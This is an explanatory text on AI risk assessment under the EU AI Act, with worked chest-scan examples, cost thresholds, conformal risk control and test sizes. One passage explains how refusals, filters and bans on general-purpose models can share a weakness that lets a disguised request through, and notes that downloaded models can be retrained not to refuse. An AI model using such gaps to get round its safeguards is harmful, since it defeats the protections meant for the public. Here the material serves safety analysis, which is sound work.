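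UK law requires safety-critical industries to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. *AI Risk Assessment* (Novelli, Casolari and colleagues, 2024) describes three ranges of risk under this principle. Some risks are so high that only extraordinary circumstances could justify them, and some are so low that good practice is enough. For risks in between, a company must keep reducing the risk until the next measure would cost grossly more than the improvement is worth. A measure that costs only somewhat more than its benefit is therefore still compulsory. According to *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023), some practitioners also require the cost to exceed the benefit by a larger margin when the risk is greater.

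The last approach is to weigh benefit against risk, as European law does for medical devices. Manufacturers must reduce risks as far as possible without making the balance of benefit and risk worse. Fraser and Bello y Villarino give the example of an electrosurgical unit, which cuts tissue with an electric current. Less power would make it safer, but below a certain level it would stop working, so the manufacturer doesn't have to go that far. But if the remaining risk is too high for the benefit, the manufacturer can't sell the device, even after doing everything possible to make it safer.

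### Different verdicts on one system

These criteria can give conflicting answers about the chest-scan software, as some more invented figures show. Before the hospital had the software, late diagnoses of collapsed lungs led to five serious harms a year. For $60,000 a year, a second radiologist could promptly check the scans that are hardest for the software to classify, which would prevent one serious harm a year. False alarms lead to 30 unnecessary procedures a year, none of which causes serious harm.

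| Criterion | Comparison | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No more than one serious harm a year | 2 against a limit of 1 | Fails |
| No worse than what it replaces | 2 against 5 before | Passes |
| As low as reasonably practicable | $60,000 a year to prevent one serious harm a year | Fails until the hospital adds the check |
| Benefit outweighs risk | 3 fewer serious harms against 30 unnecessary procedures | Depends on how bad the procedures are |

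The ALARP verdict depends on the cost of the next safety measure as well as on the risk. If the extra check cost $10 million a year, most people would call that grossly disproportionate, and the hospital could accept two serious harms a year. The last verdict depends on a value judgement, because the software passes if avoiding one serious harm is worth more than ten unnecessary procedures. That is easier to accept if the procedure is a second scan than if it is a tube through the chest wall.

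A developer can guard against choosing a criterion for convenience by fixing it in advance, and also by combining several criteria. ALARP already does this, since it rules out intolerable risks regardless of the cost of reducing them. With the second radiologist's check, the software would meet the first three criteria in the table.

### What EU law asks

Article 9(5) of the AI Act, in the European Commission's text with the 2026 amendments, requires both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk of a high-risk AI system to be "judged to be acceptable". A provider could therefore find the risks from missed collapses and false alarms acceptable separately but still have to reject them together. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible" and then, where appropriate, control those it cannot eliminate. It must also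 give the system's users the information they need.

The AI Act's article on risk management does not give a number for acceptable risk or say who decides what is acceptable. *Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Schuett, 2023), which analyses a draft of the law, notes that a separate article places the risk management duties on the provider. The provider has to repeat the process until every risk is acceptable, so in the first instance it also decides when to stop.

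The Commission's original 2021 proposal was stricter, requiring providers to reduce risks "as far as possible", a phrase from the law on medical devices. Fraser and Bello y Villarino describe the effects of the Commission's narrow reading of that phrase for devices. In 2010, the Commission objected to a standard that let manufacturers consider costs, and its drafters then clarified that manufacturers could not do so in Europe. The organisations that certify devices reported uncertainty about when a manufacturer could stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised their clients to keep the economics in a separate document, so companies probably continued to weigh costs where assessors would not see it.

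The European Parliament wanted risks to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable", with experts and outside stakeholders involved where relevant. The final AI Act adopted the Parliament's phrase "as far as technically feasible" but, in this provision, left out "reasonably" and the reference to outside stakeholders.

It is therefore still unclear how much cost matters. Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, reads Article 9(5) as a version of ALARP, so that a provider may stop when further reduction would be grossly disproportionate. This gives providers a workable stopping point, and it fits Article 9(3), which covers only risks that a provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design or information. But Article 9 never mentions gross disproportion, and technical feasibility has little to do with price. If the chest-scan developer could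 halve the misses by buying ten times as much training data, doing so would be feasible at any price. Novelli and colleagues recount an earlier EU dispute over this issue, in which the Commission sued the UK over a "reasonably practicable" test in its workplace safety law. The Court of Justice dismissed the case in 2007 without deciding whether such a test is compatible with EU law.

In May 2026, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC published prEN 18228, a draft standard for the AI Act. The draft, *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires providers to set "objective criteria for risk acceptability but does not specify acceptable risk levels". It separates the criteria for individual risks from those for the overall risk, and its definition of severity does not require a numerical measure.

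Two assessors who apply an objective criterion to the same evidence should reach the same verdict, but the criterion may still be a poor one, since "no more than 100 serious harms a year" is as objective as "no more than one". The draft *AI Risk Management* also defines acceptable risk as the level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". A company that follows it therefore has to choose a criterion on society's behalf, and the draft describes consulting affected people as useful for this.

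### Provider or public authority?

There are good reasons to let providers decide how much risk is acceptable. The Act's high-risk categories include software that grades exams, sorts job applications and controls machinery, and no single limit would suit them all. The provider usually knows most about what its system is for, what it would replace and how much further improvements would cost. Fraser and Bello y Villarino argue that acceptability depends on this context. They add that some of the riskiest systems, such as software that decides which patients need help first, could also do the most good, and that excessive costs could keep these systems from the public. A fixed limit can also become too lenient as technology improves, because a provider that already meets it has no reason to reduce risk further.

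The main objection to letting providers decide is that they pay for extra safety and profit from an early release. Fraser and Bello y Villarino point to Google, which announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it was willing to accept to keep up with OpenAI. Such a decision can affect other companies too, because providers often justify their measures by the "state of the art", which tends to mean good industry practice, and the largest companies do much to shape that practice. Fraser and Bello y Villarino don't think standards bodies are well placed to decide either, since their members come mostly from industry and have little experience with human rights.

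In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that a public authority decide how much risk is acceptable. Before any test, the authority would publish the highest permitted probability of failure and the conditions in which that limit applies, such as the amount of glare a car's camera must handle. Testers would then use a statistical method to check whether the system stays within the limit.

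One argument is that no engineering calculation can determine the permitted probability of failure, because it is a value judgement. Setting a speed limit involves a similar judgement. People still die when drivers obey the limit, but society tolerates those deaths because it values mobility. AI developers often make the equivalent choice implicitly, for example in how they train a system, so outsiders have no chance to object. If developers publish a limit, the people affected can challenge it, and testers can use it to judge whether a measured failure rate is a pass or a fail.

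Levy and Perl do not say how the authority should choose its figure. In their worked example, an emergency-braking system for cars, they borrow aviation's limit of one in a billion per hour. That limit came from the accident record of aircraft and an assumption about how many dangerous failures an aircraft can have. Cars have a different accident record and different failures, and a car can usually stop at the roadside when something goes wrong.

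A permitted failure rate also limits only an indicator of risk, not the harm itself. If a regulator allowed the chest-scan software to miss 2.5% of collapsed lungs, there would be one serious harm a year at the example hospital, but two if the missed patients were twice as likely to be seriously harmed. A regulator concerned with protecting patients would do better to limit the harm and make the provider work out the miss rate that would meet that limit.

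Levy and Perl's argument about who should decide is stronger than their choice of number, and it is most convincing for established uses with good records. A medical regulator could look at how often doctors miss collapsed lungs, consult patients and set a limit per 20,000 scans. For a new kind of system with no record, the regulator might know even less than the provider, and a precise limit would be largely a guess. Fraser and Bello y Villarino propose that regulators issue guidance on acceptable risk, with input from the people affected, and that companies apply it to their own systems. This would keep some of the flexibility while making it harder for a company to set its own standard. It would also fit the Commission's statement, which they quote, that judging an acceptable level of risk is "an eminently political responsibility".

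### Can harm to rights be put on a scale?

All the figures so far count injuries or failures, but harm to fundamental rights is harder to quantify. Under the draft standard, reading someone's private information without consent interferes with their right to privacy, even if nothing bad follows and they never find out. An analyst could in principle count such events, but judging how serious each one is would be much harder. As Gasiola and colleagues point out, the harm may be a loss of control over one's own life or a fear of future misuse, neither of which leaves visible evidence.

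Courts sometimes put a price on these harms. Gasiola and colleagues cite a case in which an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred to another country. But compensation for one person doesn't show how much privacy is worth to society. In its impact assessment for the AI Act, the Commission concluded that the effects on fundamental rights could not be expressed in money.

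Gasiola and colleagues prefer ranking harms to pricing them, and court decisions also provide some evidence for such a ranking. A judge who puts data protection ahead of a company's freedom to do business has ranked the two interests in that case. Some scholars go further and score interferences on a geometric scale, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. These scores have the same weakness as those in failure mode and effects analysis. If a slight interference scores 1 and a serious one 4, four slight interferences count as much as one serious one, which the ranking alone cannot justify.

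Some rights are also absolute, which means that nothing justifies limiting them, not even a national emergency. A criterion of "no more than one violation a year" makes little sense for such a right, because it treats one violation a year as acceptable. Yet no developer can guarantee that a system will never cause a violation. A low estimated probability can be evidence that the developer has taken precautions, but it can't make a violation acceptable.

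### The four-fifths rule

Discrimination is easier to measure than many other harms to rights, because analysts can compare how a system treats different groups. In 1978, four US federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb for hiring. If a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the rate for the most-selected group, the agencies generally regard this as evidence of "adverse impact", meaning that the selection method puts the group at a disadvantage.

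Suppose a CV-screening tool passes 100 of 200 men and 70 of 200 women. The pass rates are 50% and 35%, a ratio of 0.7, which is below the four-fifths (0.8) threshold. If it passed 82 women, the ratio would be 0.82, above the threshold. Either result is only a first indication of whether the tool discriminates. An employer whose tool falls below the threshold can try to show that the selection method is necessary for the job, and one whose tool is above it can still be found to discriminate.

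The ratio can mislead. It is unstable in small groups. If the tool passes five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.6, but passing one more woman would raise it to 0.8. The ratio also depends on which outcome the employer counts. If a lenient tool passes 98% of men and 90% of women, the ratio of the pass rates is 0.92, which looks fine, but the tool rejects women five times as often as men.

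The rule also does not measure whether the tool chooses the right people. A tool that selected men on merit and women at random could have a perfect ratio of 1 but would treat qualified women badly. The ratio also excludes people who never applied, perhaps because the job advertisement was shown mainly to men.

New York City applies the same measure to automated hiring tools. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in 2023, an employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The auditor calculates the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. The audit does not have to cover age or disability.

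The city's law also sets no minimum ratio. A tool with a ratio of 0.5 satisfies the audit requirement as long as the employer publishes the figure, although other laws against discrimination still apply. Applicants and regulators can therefore see the ratio, but the law gives them no criterion for judging whether it is acceptable. The EU's Article 9(5) does require providers to meet an acceptability criterion, but doesn't define it numerically.

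### Severity first

If severity can only be ranked, analysts cannot multiply it by probability to get an expected harm. Gasiola and colleagues suggest that a regulator first sort systems by the worst interference they could cause, then estimate probabilities only for those above a certain level of severity.

Considering severity first can change which systems receive attention. Suppose severity did have a numerical scale, and one system had a 1-in-100,000 chance of a harm with severity 1,000, while another had a 10% chance of a harm with severity 1. Their expected harms would be 0.01 and 0.1, so a regulator who looked only at expected harm would worry more about the second system. A regulator who started with severity would examine the first and might never look at the second.

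Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act implicitly puts severity before probability. It bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places, apart from specified exceptions, regardless of how likely harm is in a particular case. The uses it lists as high-risk are likewise those with potentially severe effects. A low probability of harm can matter only after that, because a provider may argue that its system poses no significant risk and should therefore be exempt from the high-risk rules.

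This reading explains the Act's categories better than expected harm does, but it can overlook small harms that add up. Gasiola and colleagues themselves give the example of social media posts that each slightly affect a user's mental health. A regulator who judged the severity of a single post would stop assessing the platform at the first step, however many posts people saw. To avoid this, the regulator would have to judge how severe the total effect on a user is over a longer period, such as a year.

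### Risk hacking

Choices like these give providers more room for the "risk hacking" that Gasiola and colleagues warn about. A provider can make a system look safer by collecting too little data. If it tests the chest-scan software on only 50 collapsed lungs and sees no misses, it could report a miss rate of zero, and therefore a risk of zero. Yet at 95% confidence, the true miss rate could still be almost 6%. A provider that treats an event as impossible because it has not happened yet has a reason to stop looking for it.

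The danger is greatest where providers assess their own systems, such as when they claim that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations. The chest-scan developer might have to report the risk per scan and per year, along with the highest miss rate compatible with the test results. A regulator could then see whether the software meets the criterion on all of these measures or only on the one that suits the developer.

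## How does a risk estimate change the design?

The chest-scan software leads to two serious harms a year, one more than the limit in the example. The developer therefore has to find changes that remove at least half of the risk. Engineers usually look for these changes in a fixed order, called the hierarchy of controls. They first try to remove the hazard by changing the design, then add protection against whatever remains, and rely on warnings and training last.

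The order reflects how much each control depends on people. If the developer retrains the software to recognise faint collapses, patients benefit without doctors doing anything. A line in the manual about small collapses helps only if the doctor has read it and remembers it on a busy night shift.

Article 9(5) of the AI Act follows the same order, and the draft standard *AI Risk Management* has a clause on the hierarchy, followed by one on verifying that the controls work. In its guide to the Act, AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, also lists other responses to a risk, such as accepting it, avoiding it by giving up the activity, or transferring it by buying insurance, which may pay for an injury but does not prevent it.

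### Finding the step that matters most

Sensitivity analysis means changing one number in a risk model at a time and recalculating the result. If the model only multiplies its factors together, halving any one of them halves the risk, so the developer also has to consider how much each factor could realistically change. The table shows this analysis for the invented fault tree and event tree of the chest-scan software.

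| Change | Serious harms per year |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0 |
| The quality check rejects every blurred scan | 1.6 |
| The software overlooks 2% of visible collapses instead of 4% | 1.2 |
| Radiologists notice 90% of the misses in time instead of 80% | 1.0 |
| Radiologists notice only 70% of the misses in time | 3.0 |

Raising the rate from 80% to 90% halves the number of misses that nobody notices in time. More can also go wrong at this same step than at any other.

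Sensitivity analysis can also show what to measure next. Suppose tests put the miss rate between 4% and 6%, which gives 1.6 to 2.4 serious harms a year. If nobody has measured how often radiologists notice a miss, and the rate could be anywhere from 60% to 90%, that uncertainty gives a range of 1 to 4 serious harms a year. The developer would then learn more by observing radiologists than by testing the software again.

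Murray and colleagues recommend the same approach for AI misuse. They look for the factor whose uncertainty most raises the upper end of the estimate, and for the expert disagreements that most change the result. They expect quantities, such as the number of attack attempts, to need attention before probabilities, because quantities have no upper limit. They also suggest working backwards from a risk threshold to the amount of protection it requires, then measuring whether the safeguards provide that much.

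Changing one number at a time can mislead when the numbers are linked. For instance, if better software made radiologists less watchful, the risk would fall by less than the table shows.

### Choosing an alarm threshold by cost

The software gives each scan a probability *p* that it shows a collapsed lung, and flags the scan if *p* is above a threshold. A flag is a mistake if the lung is healthy, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_false, where C_false is the cost of a false alarm. Not flagging has an expected cost of *p* × C_miss, where C_miss is the cost of a miss. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

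*p* × C_miss > (1 − *p*) × C_false

which rearranges to

*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived this rule and pointed out that the costs need not be monetary. The threshold is 50% if both errors are equally bad, and it falls as misses become worse relative to false alarms.

Suppose 5% of the software's 600 false alarms a year lead to an unnecessary procedure, which gives the 30 procedures in the earlier example. The hospital and its patients judge one serious harm to be as bad as ten unnecessary procedures. Since 10% of misses cause serious harm, the average miss is as bad as one procedure, and the average false alarm is as bad as 0.05 of a procedure. The threshold is then 0.05 / 1.05, or about 4.8%. If they judged a serious harm to be as bad as 50 procedures, the threshold would be about 1%.

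The right threshold depends on the use. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* that a threshold of 10% means accepting nine false alarms for each correct detection. That may be acceptable when deciding whether to prescribe statins, which do relatively little harm, but a decision about major surgery needs a higher threshold.

Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. In a well-known set of German loan data, refusing a bad customer costs 0 and refusing a good one costs 1, although the bank's cash is the same after either refusal. The hospital could make a similar mistake if it counted the radiologist's time checking an alarm only when the alarm is false, because that time also slightly reduces the gain from flagging a real collapse.

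The rule works only if the probabilities are accurate. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) gives two checks. Flagging by the software is better than flagging nobody if the share of real cases among the flagged patients is above the threshold. It is better than flagging everybody if the share among the unflagged patients is below the threshold. In the example, 380 of the 980 flagged scans (39%) and 20 of the 19,020 unflagged scans (0.1%) show a collapse, so the software passes both checks at the 4.8% threshold. Software that passes both checks can still have errors in the scores close to the threshold, where a small error changes the decision.

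Accurate probabilities can also become wrong when the software is used in a different place. Suppose an emergency department uses it on patients of whom 10% have a collapsed lung, compared with 2% at the first hospital. By Elkan's formula for such a change, a scan that would have a 5% chance of showing a collapse at the first hospital has a 22% chance in the emergency department. The formula assumes that only the proportion of sick patients differs, and that collapsed lungs look the same on the scans in both places.

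When the probabilities are unreliable but still rank the scans well, the developer can choose the threshold by experiment. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes a method that tries many thresholds on a separate set of cases and keeps the one with the lowest total cost.

The threshold with the least total harm may still allow more serious harms than the limit permits. Suppose a lower threshold would cut misses from 20 to 10 a year but raise false alarms from 600 to 1,600 and unnecessary procedures from 30 to 80. It would prevent one serious harm a year but add 50 unnecessary procedures. If a serious harm is only as bad as ten procedures, the change would do more harm than it prevents, but the software would still need it to meet the limit unless some other improvement were made.

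### Setting the threshold from a risk target

A developer can also start from the error rate that the limit allows. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) shows how to do this with a calibration set, a collection of cases with known correct answers.

The software has a setting λ, and a higher λ makes it more cautious, so that it flags more scans. Each case in the calibration set has a loss, which here is 1 if the software misses the collapse and 0 if it flags it. R(λ) is the average loss over the *n* calibration cases, B is the largest possible loss, and α is the target. The developer chooses the smallest λ for which

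*n* / (*n* + 1) × R(λ) + B / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

Suppose the developer has 400 calibration scans that show collapsed lungs and wants a miss rate of at most 2.5%. The condition becomes (misses + 1) / 401 ≤ 0.025, which permits 9 misses. It doesn't permit 10, which is exactly 2.5% of 400, because the formula counts the next patient, whose result is still unknown, as a miss. With fewer than 39 such scans, the condition would fail even if there were no misses.

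The method assumes that the calibration cases and the next patient are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival was equally likely. A new type of scanner could break this assumption. The loss must also have an upper limit and never rise as the software becomes more cautious. Counting misses works because flagging more scans cannot create a miss. Counting both misses and false alarms would not, and Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the method can then fail by almost any amount.

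Their remedy is to replace the loss at each setting with the worst loss at that setting or any more cautious one. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this with a variant that adjusts the average loss instead of each case's loss. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead relies on stability, which roughly means that one extra case should hardly affect how well the chosen setting performs.

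If the assumptions hold, the expected miss rate is at most 2.5%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that this is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over patients. If many developers each calibrated the same software on their own 400 scans, their miss rates would average no more than 2.5%, but almost half of the developers would have a rate above that. About one in twenty would have a true miss rate above 3.9%, which means nearly 16 misses a year at the example hospital instead of 10.

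Angelopoulos and colleagues saw this scatter when they tested the method on images of growths in the gut. They calibrated a program on 1,000 images so that it would miss, on average, no more than 10% of a growth's area, and repeated this with 1,000 random splits of the data. The average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many splits were above 10%. To show that a particular version meets its target, a developer needs a separate test on new cases.

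### When two checks fail together

A second check is a common protection. If two programs each miss 5% of collapsed lungs and their errors are independent, both miss the same collapse 0.25% of the time, or once a year at the example hospital. But a faint collapse or a badly placed patient can make both programs miss the collapse. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, explains that such a shared cause can undo the benefit of a backup.

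Engineers often estimate the effect by assuming that a fixed share of failures has a common cause. If that share is a tenth, a common cause makes both programs fail together in 0.5% of cases. Each program also has a 4.5% chance of failing separately, so both fail by coincidence in another 0.2% of cases (4.5% × 4.5%). The total is about 0.7%, nearly three times the figure for independent errors. Adding a third program with the same weakness would only lower the total to about 0.5%, so the developer would do better to find out what the programs have in common.

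Developers of general-purpose models often use one model to check another. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relation between the error rates of two checkers, p₁ and p₂, and the rate at which both are wrong:

joint error = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is zero if the errors are independent. One study tested 15 models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, the correlation averaged 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. If two chest-scan programs had a correlation of 0.26, they would jointly miss about 1.5% of collapses, six times as many as independent programs would.

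Pairing models from different families hardly reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted, which was 8.9% for mixed pairs and 9.8% for same-family pairs. With a second type of classifier, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs, although their errors were less correlated. Each checker's accuracy mattered about as much as the correlation between errors, so a more accurate checker from the same family can be the better choice.

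Gorbett and colleagues also propose a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They give both models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models label both claims true, they must share an error. The test cannot detect cases in which both models confidently label the false claim true and the true claim false.

Other studies confirm that models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, rather than the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, so they are not necessarily better backups for each other. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models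 got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the vote often went to a wrong answer that many models shared.

### Do people catch the errors?

People who see the software's answer may be influenced by it, even though a human check seems more independent than a second program. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, asked radiologists to read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, once without AI and three times with what they believed were AI results. The researchers had chosen the results themselves and labelled four X-rays of patients with lung cancer as normal.

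Without AI, the radiologists missed 2.7% of these four cancers. When shown the false results, they missed 33% if they believed the hospital would keep the AI's answer on file, and 27% if they believed it would not. They missed 21% when the supposed AI also drew boxes around suspicious areas on other scans. Design details seem to matter, but the analysis covered only five radiologists and four cases. The session with boxes always came last, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

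*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews further evidence. In one experiment, radiologists with little experience rated 80% of mammograms correctly when a suggestion presented as an AI's was right, and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. In another experiment, ten breast-screening readers found 71% of a set of cancers without AI, but only 39% with an AI that had missed them.

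If radiologists at the example hospital noticed 39% of the missed collapses in time instead of 80%, the software would lead to about six serious harms a year, more than the five before the hospital introduced it. Breast screening is a different task, so this is not a forecast, but it shows why the developer shouldn't assume that radiologists will be as careful with the software as they were without it.

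These experiments contained far more AI errors than normal practice does, and mistakes had no consequences for patients. Trials in real clinics are better for measuring the overall effect. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, which Sánchez also reviews, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists, and cut the reading work by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI. AI can improve detection overall even if doctors are worse at catching the cases it misses. A risk model with a separate step for human review still has to include the rate at which doctors catch those cases.

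Doctors are good at catching some kinds of error. In the trial described in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, 6.5% of the model's responses contained invented details that mattered clinically, and cardiologists identified most of them. Many of these were easy to check, such as a finding that was not in the scan report. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to AI more when its answer is harder to verify, and explanations do not reliably help.

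Training may not be enough either. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned worse when a language model gave them wrong advice. All the participants had taken the course, so the trial could not show whether the course helped. A hospital can make the human check more independent by having the radiologist record an opinion before seeing the software's result, though this saves less time.

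### Limiting where and by whom a system is used

A developer can also exclude the situations in which a system performs worst. Suppose 40 of the 400 collapsed lungs each year appear on scans from an old portable scanner. The software misses 14% of those and 4% of the rest, which gives the same total of 20 misses as before. If the developer excluded scans from the portable scanner, the software would miss about 14 collapses a year, and those misses would lead to about 1.4 serious harms.

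But the patients on the portable scanner still need a diagnosis. Before the hospital had the software, five of its 400 collapsed lungs a year led to serious harm. At that rate, the 40 excluded patients would suffer 0.5 serious harms a year, bringing the hospital's total to 1.9, almost the same as before the restriction. A restriction lowers the total risk only if people have a safer alternative. Self-driving cars have similar restrictions on roads and weather.

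For general-purpose models, restrictions mainly limit who can use the model and for what. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, screen requests and answers with separate software, ban suspicious accounts, and offer the riskiest abilities only to users whose identity and purpose they have checked. In Murray and colleagues' risk model, refusals and screening lower the chance that an attempt succeeds, bans reduce the number of attempts, and identity checks reduce the number of attackers.

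These layers can share weaknesses too. Suppose three layers each stop 90% of harmful requests. If they failed independently, 0.1% would get past all three. If a tenth of each layer's failures had a common cause, such as a disguise that works against every layer, about 1.1% would get through. An attacker who made 100 attempts would then have about a two-in-three chance of succeeding at least once. A ban after five attempts would cut this to about 5% per account, but the attacker could open new accounts unless the developer checked identities. Attackers also learn from failed attempts, so the true figures would be higher.

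Strict screening also blocks some harmless requests. Suppose 10 in every million requests are harmful, and a filter stops 9 of them but blocks 0.1% of harmless requests. For every 9 harmful requests it stopped, it would block about 1,000 harmless ones. The developer could accept this if the harm were serious enough, or use the filter only to select requests for a slower, more accurate check. None of these controls is secure if anyone can download the model, because users can then run it without the developer's filters and retrain it not to refuse.

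### Two designs with the same risk

The chest-scan developer now has two ways to reduce serious harms to one a year. Design A uses the lower alarm threshold and halves the miss rate to 2.5%. Design B keeps the miss rate at 5%, but the hospital pays a second radiologist to read the most doubtful scans quickly, which halves the chance that a miss leads to serious harm.

| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
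| Missed collapses per year | 10 | 20 |
| Chance of serious harm per miss | 10% | 5% |
| Serious harms per year | 1 | 1 |
| False alarms per year | 1,600 | 600 |
| Unnecessary procedures per year | 80 | 30 |
| Added burden for the hospital | 1,000 more alarms to check | $60,000 for the second radiologist |

Design A ranks higher in the hierarchy of controls because it changes the software and does not depend on a person being available, but it creates a new burden for healthy patients. Design B prevents the same number of serious harms with 50 fewer procedures, so it is the better choice if the hospital can afford the radiologist and guarantee the fast reading.

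The two designs also fail in different ways. If a quarter of the misses happened at night, when nobody was available for the fast reading, Design B would lead to 1.25 serious harms a year and exceed the limit. If a new scanner caused ten extra misses a year, Design A would lead to 2 serious harms and Design B to 1.5, because each miss is less dangerous under Design B.

Each design would need different evidence. The developer can measure Design A's miss rate on stored scans, but also has to check whether the ten collapses it newly catches are as dangerous as the ten it still misses. If the newly caught ones are milder, serious harms will fall by less than half. For Design B, the hospital has to measure how quickly the radiologist reads the scans and how often the reading changes a patient's treatment.

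Combining the designs would give 10 misses with a 5% chance of harm each, or one serious harm every two years. This assumes that neither measure weakens the other, which may not be true. Article 9(4) of the AI Act requires providers to consider how the Act's requirements interact when they choose measures. If the 1,000 extra false alarms took up so much of the second radiologist's time that the fast reading no longer helped, the hospital would be back to one serious harm a year and would also have 80 unnecessary procedures and the $60,000 bill.

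## How much testing does a risk target require?

The two designs meet the limit of one serious harm a year only if their error rates are as low as the developer believes. Design A may miss no more than 2.5% of collapsed lungs, and Design B no more than 5%. The developer can test the software only on a sample of scans, and a version that misses too many collapsed lungs can still do well on a small sample by luck. The number of test cases needed therefore depends on the maximum miss rate and on how small the developer wants the chance of passing such a version to be.

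### Tests without a failure

Suppose the software misses a share *p* of collapsed lungs and the test cases are independent. It then has a chance of 1 − *p* of catching each collapse, and a chance of (1 − *p*)ⁿ of catching *n* in a row. If a version with a miss rate of *p* should have at most a 5% chance of such a perfect run, then

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

Design A must therefore detect 119 collapsed lungs without a miss, and Design B must detect 59. After a perfect run of 119, the upper confidence bound, the highest miss rate still compatible with the results at 95% confidence, is 2.5%.

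When *p* is small, the formula simplifies to *n* ≈ 3/*p*, because ln(0.05) is almost −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. 300 tests without a failure therefore give an upper bound on *p* of about 1% at 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

Only scans that show a collapse count towards the 119. These make up 2% of all scans, so the developer would have to go through about 6,000 to find enough.

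Design B needs only 59 cases to test the software, but the hospital also has to show that the second radiologist's fast reading lowers the chance of serious harm from a miss to 5%. By the same formula, that takes 59 missed collapses, none of which leads to serious harm. With 20 misses a year, the hospital would need about three years to observe that many. It could get an answer sooner by mixing old missed scans into the radiologist's work, but it would then have to estimate how many of the patients would have come to harm.

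Using two tests also raises the chance of a wrong answer. If each has a 5% chance of passing something it should reject, the chance that at least one does so could be almost 10%. To keep that combined chance at 5%, the developer would need 72 cases in each test instead of 59.

### Allowing a few misses

A test that allows no misses can often reject good software. If Design A really misses only 1% of collapses, its chance of detecting all 119 in the test is 0.99¹¹⁹, or about 30%. The test would reject it about 70% of the time, although its miss rate is well within the limit. The chance that a test passes a system that meets the limit is the test's power. A plan that allows some misses has more power, but it needs more cases to be no more likely to pass software that exceeds the limit.

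| Misses allowed | Collapsed lungs needed | Chance of passing if the true miss rate is 1% | Chance of passing if it is 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 119 | 30% | 5% |
| 2 | 250 | 54% | 5% |
| 6 | 471 | 80% | 5% |

The last plan needs more collapses than the example hospital sees in a year, but it makes a pass both more likely and more convincing. Suppose half of the versions that reach testing miss 1% of collapses and the other half miss 2.5%. The worse versions would make up 14% of those that pass the 119-case test and 6% of those that pass the 471-case test.

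Such a test is stricter than the calibration method in the previous section, which controls only the average miss rate and permitted nine misses in 400 cases. To show with 95% confidence that one particular version misses less than 2.5% of cases, the developer can allow only four misses in the same number of cases.

The developer has to choose the plan before seeing any results. A plan with 188 cases can allow one miss. But if the developer tested 119 cases, saw one miss and only then extended the test to 188, a version with a 2.5% miss rate would have about a 7.5% chance of passing instead of 5%. If a developer tested ten versions with that miss rate, each on 119 new cases, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one passed.

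### Rates too low to test

A lower limit requires more tests, so testing becomes impractical for the rarest failures. Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the formula to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. US road crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. Self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would take 12.5 years.

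That is the best case. If the cars were really 20% safer than human drivers, showing this would take 5 billion miles of testing for 50% power and 11 billion for 80%. The same fleet would need about 500 years to complete the longer test. If the cars were only 5% safer, the distance would rise to 215 billion miles, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the miles needed.

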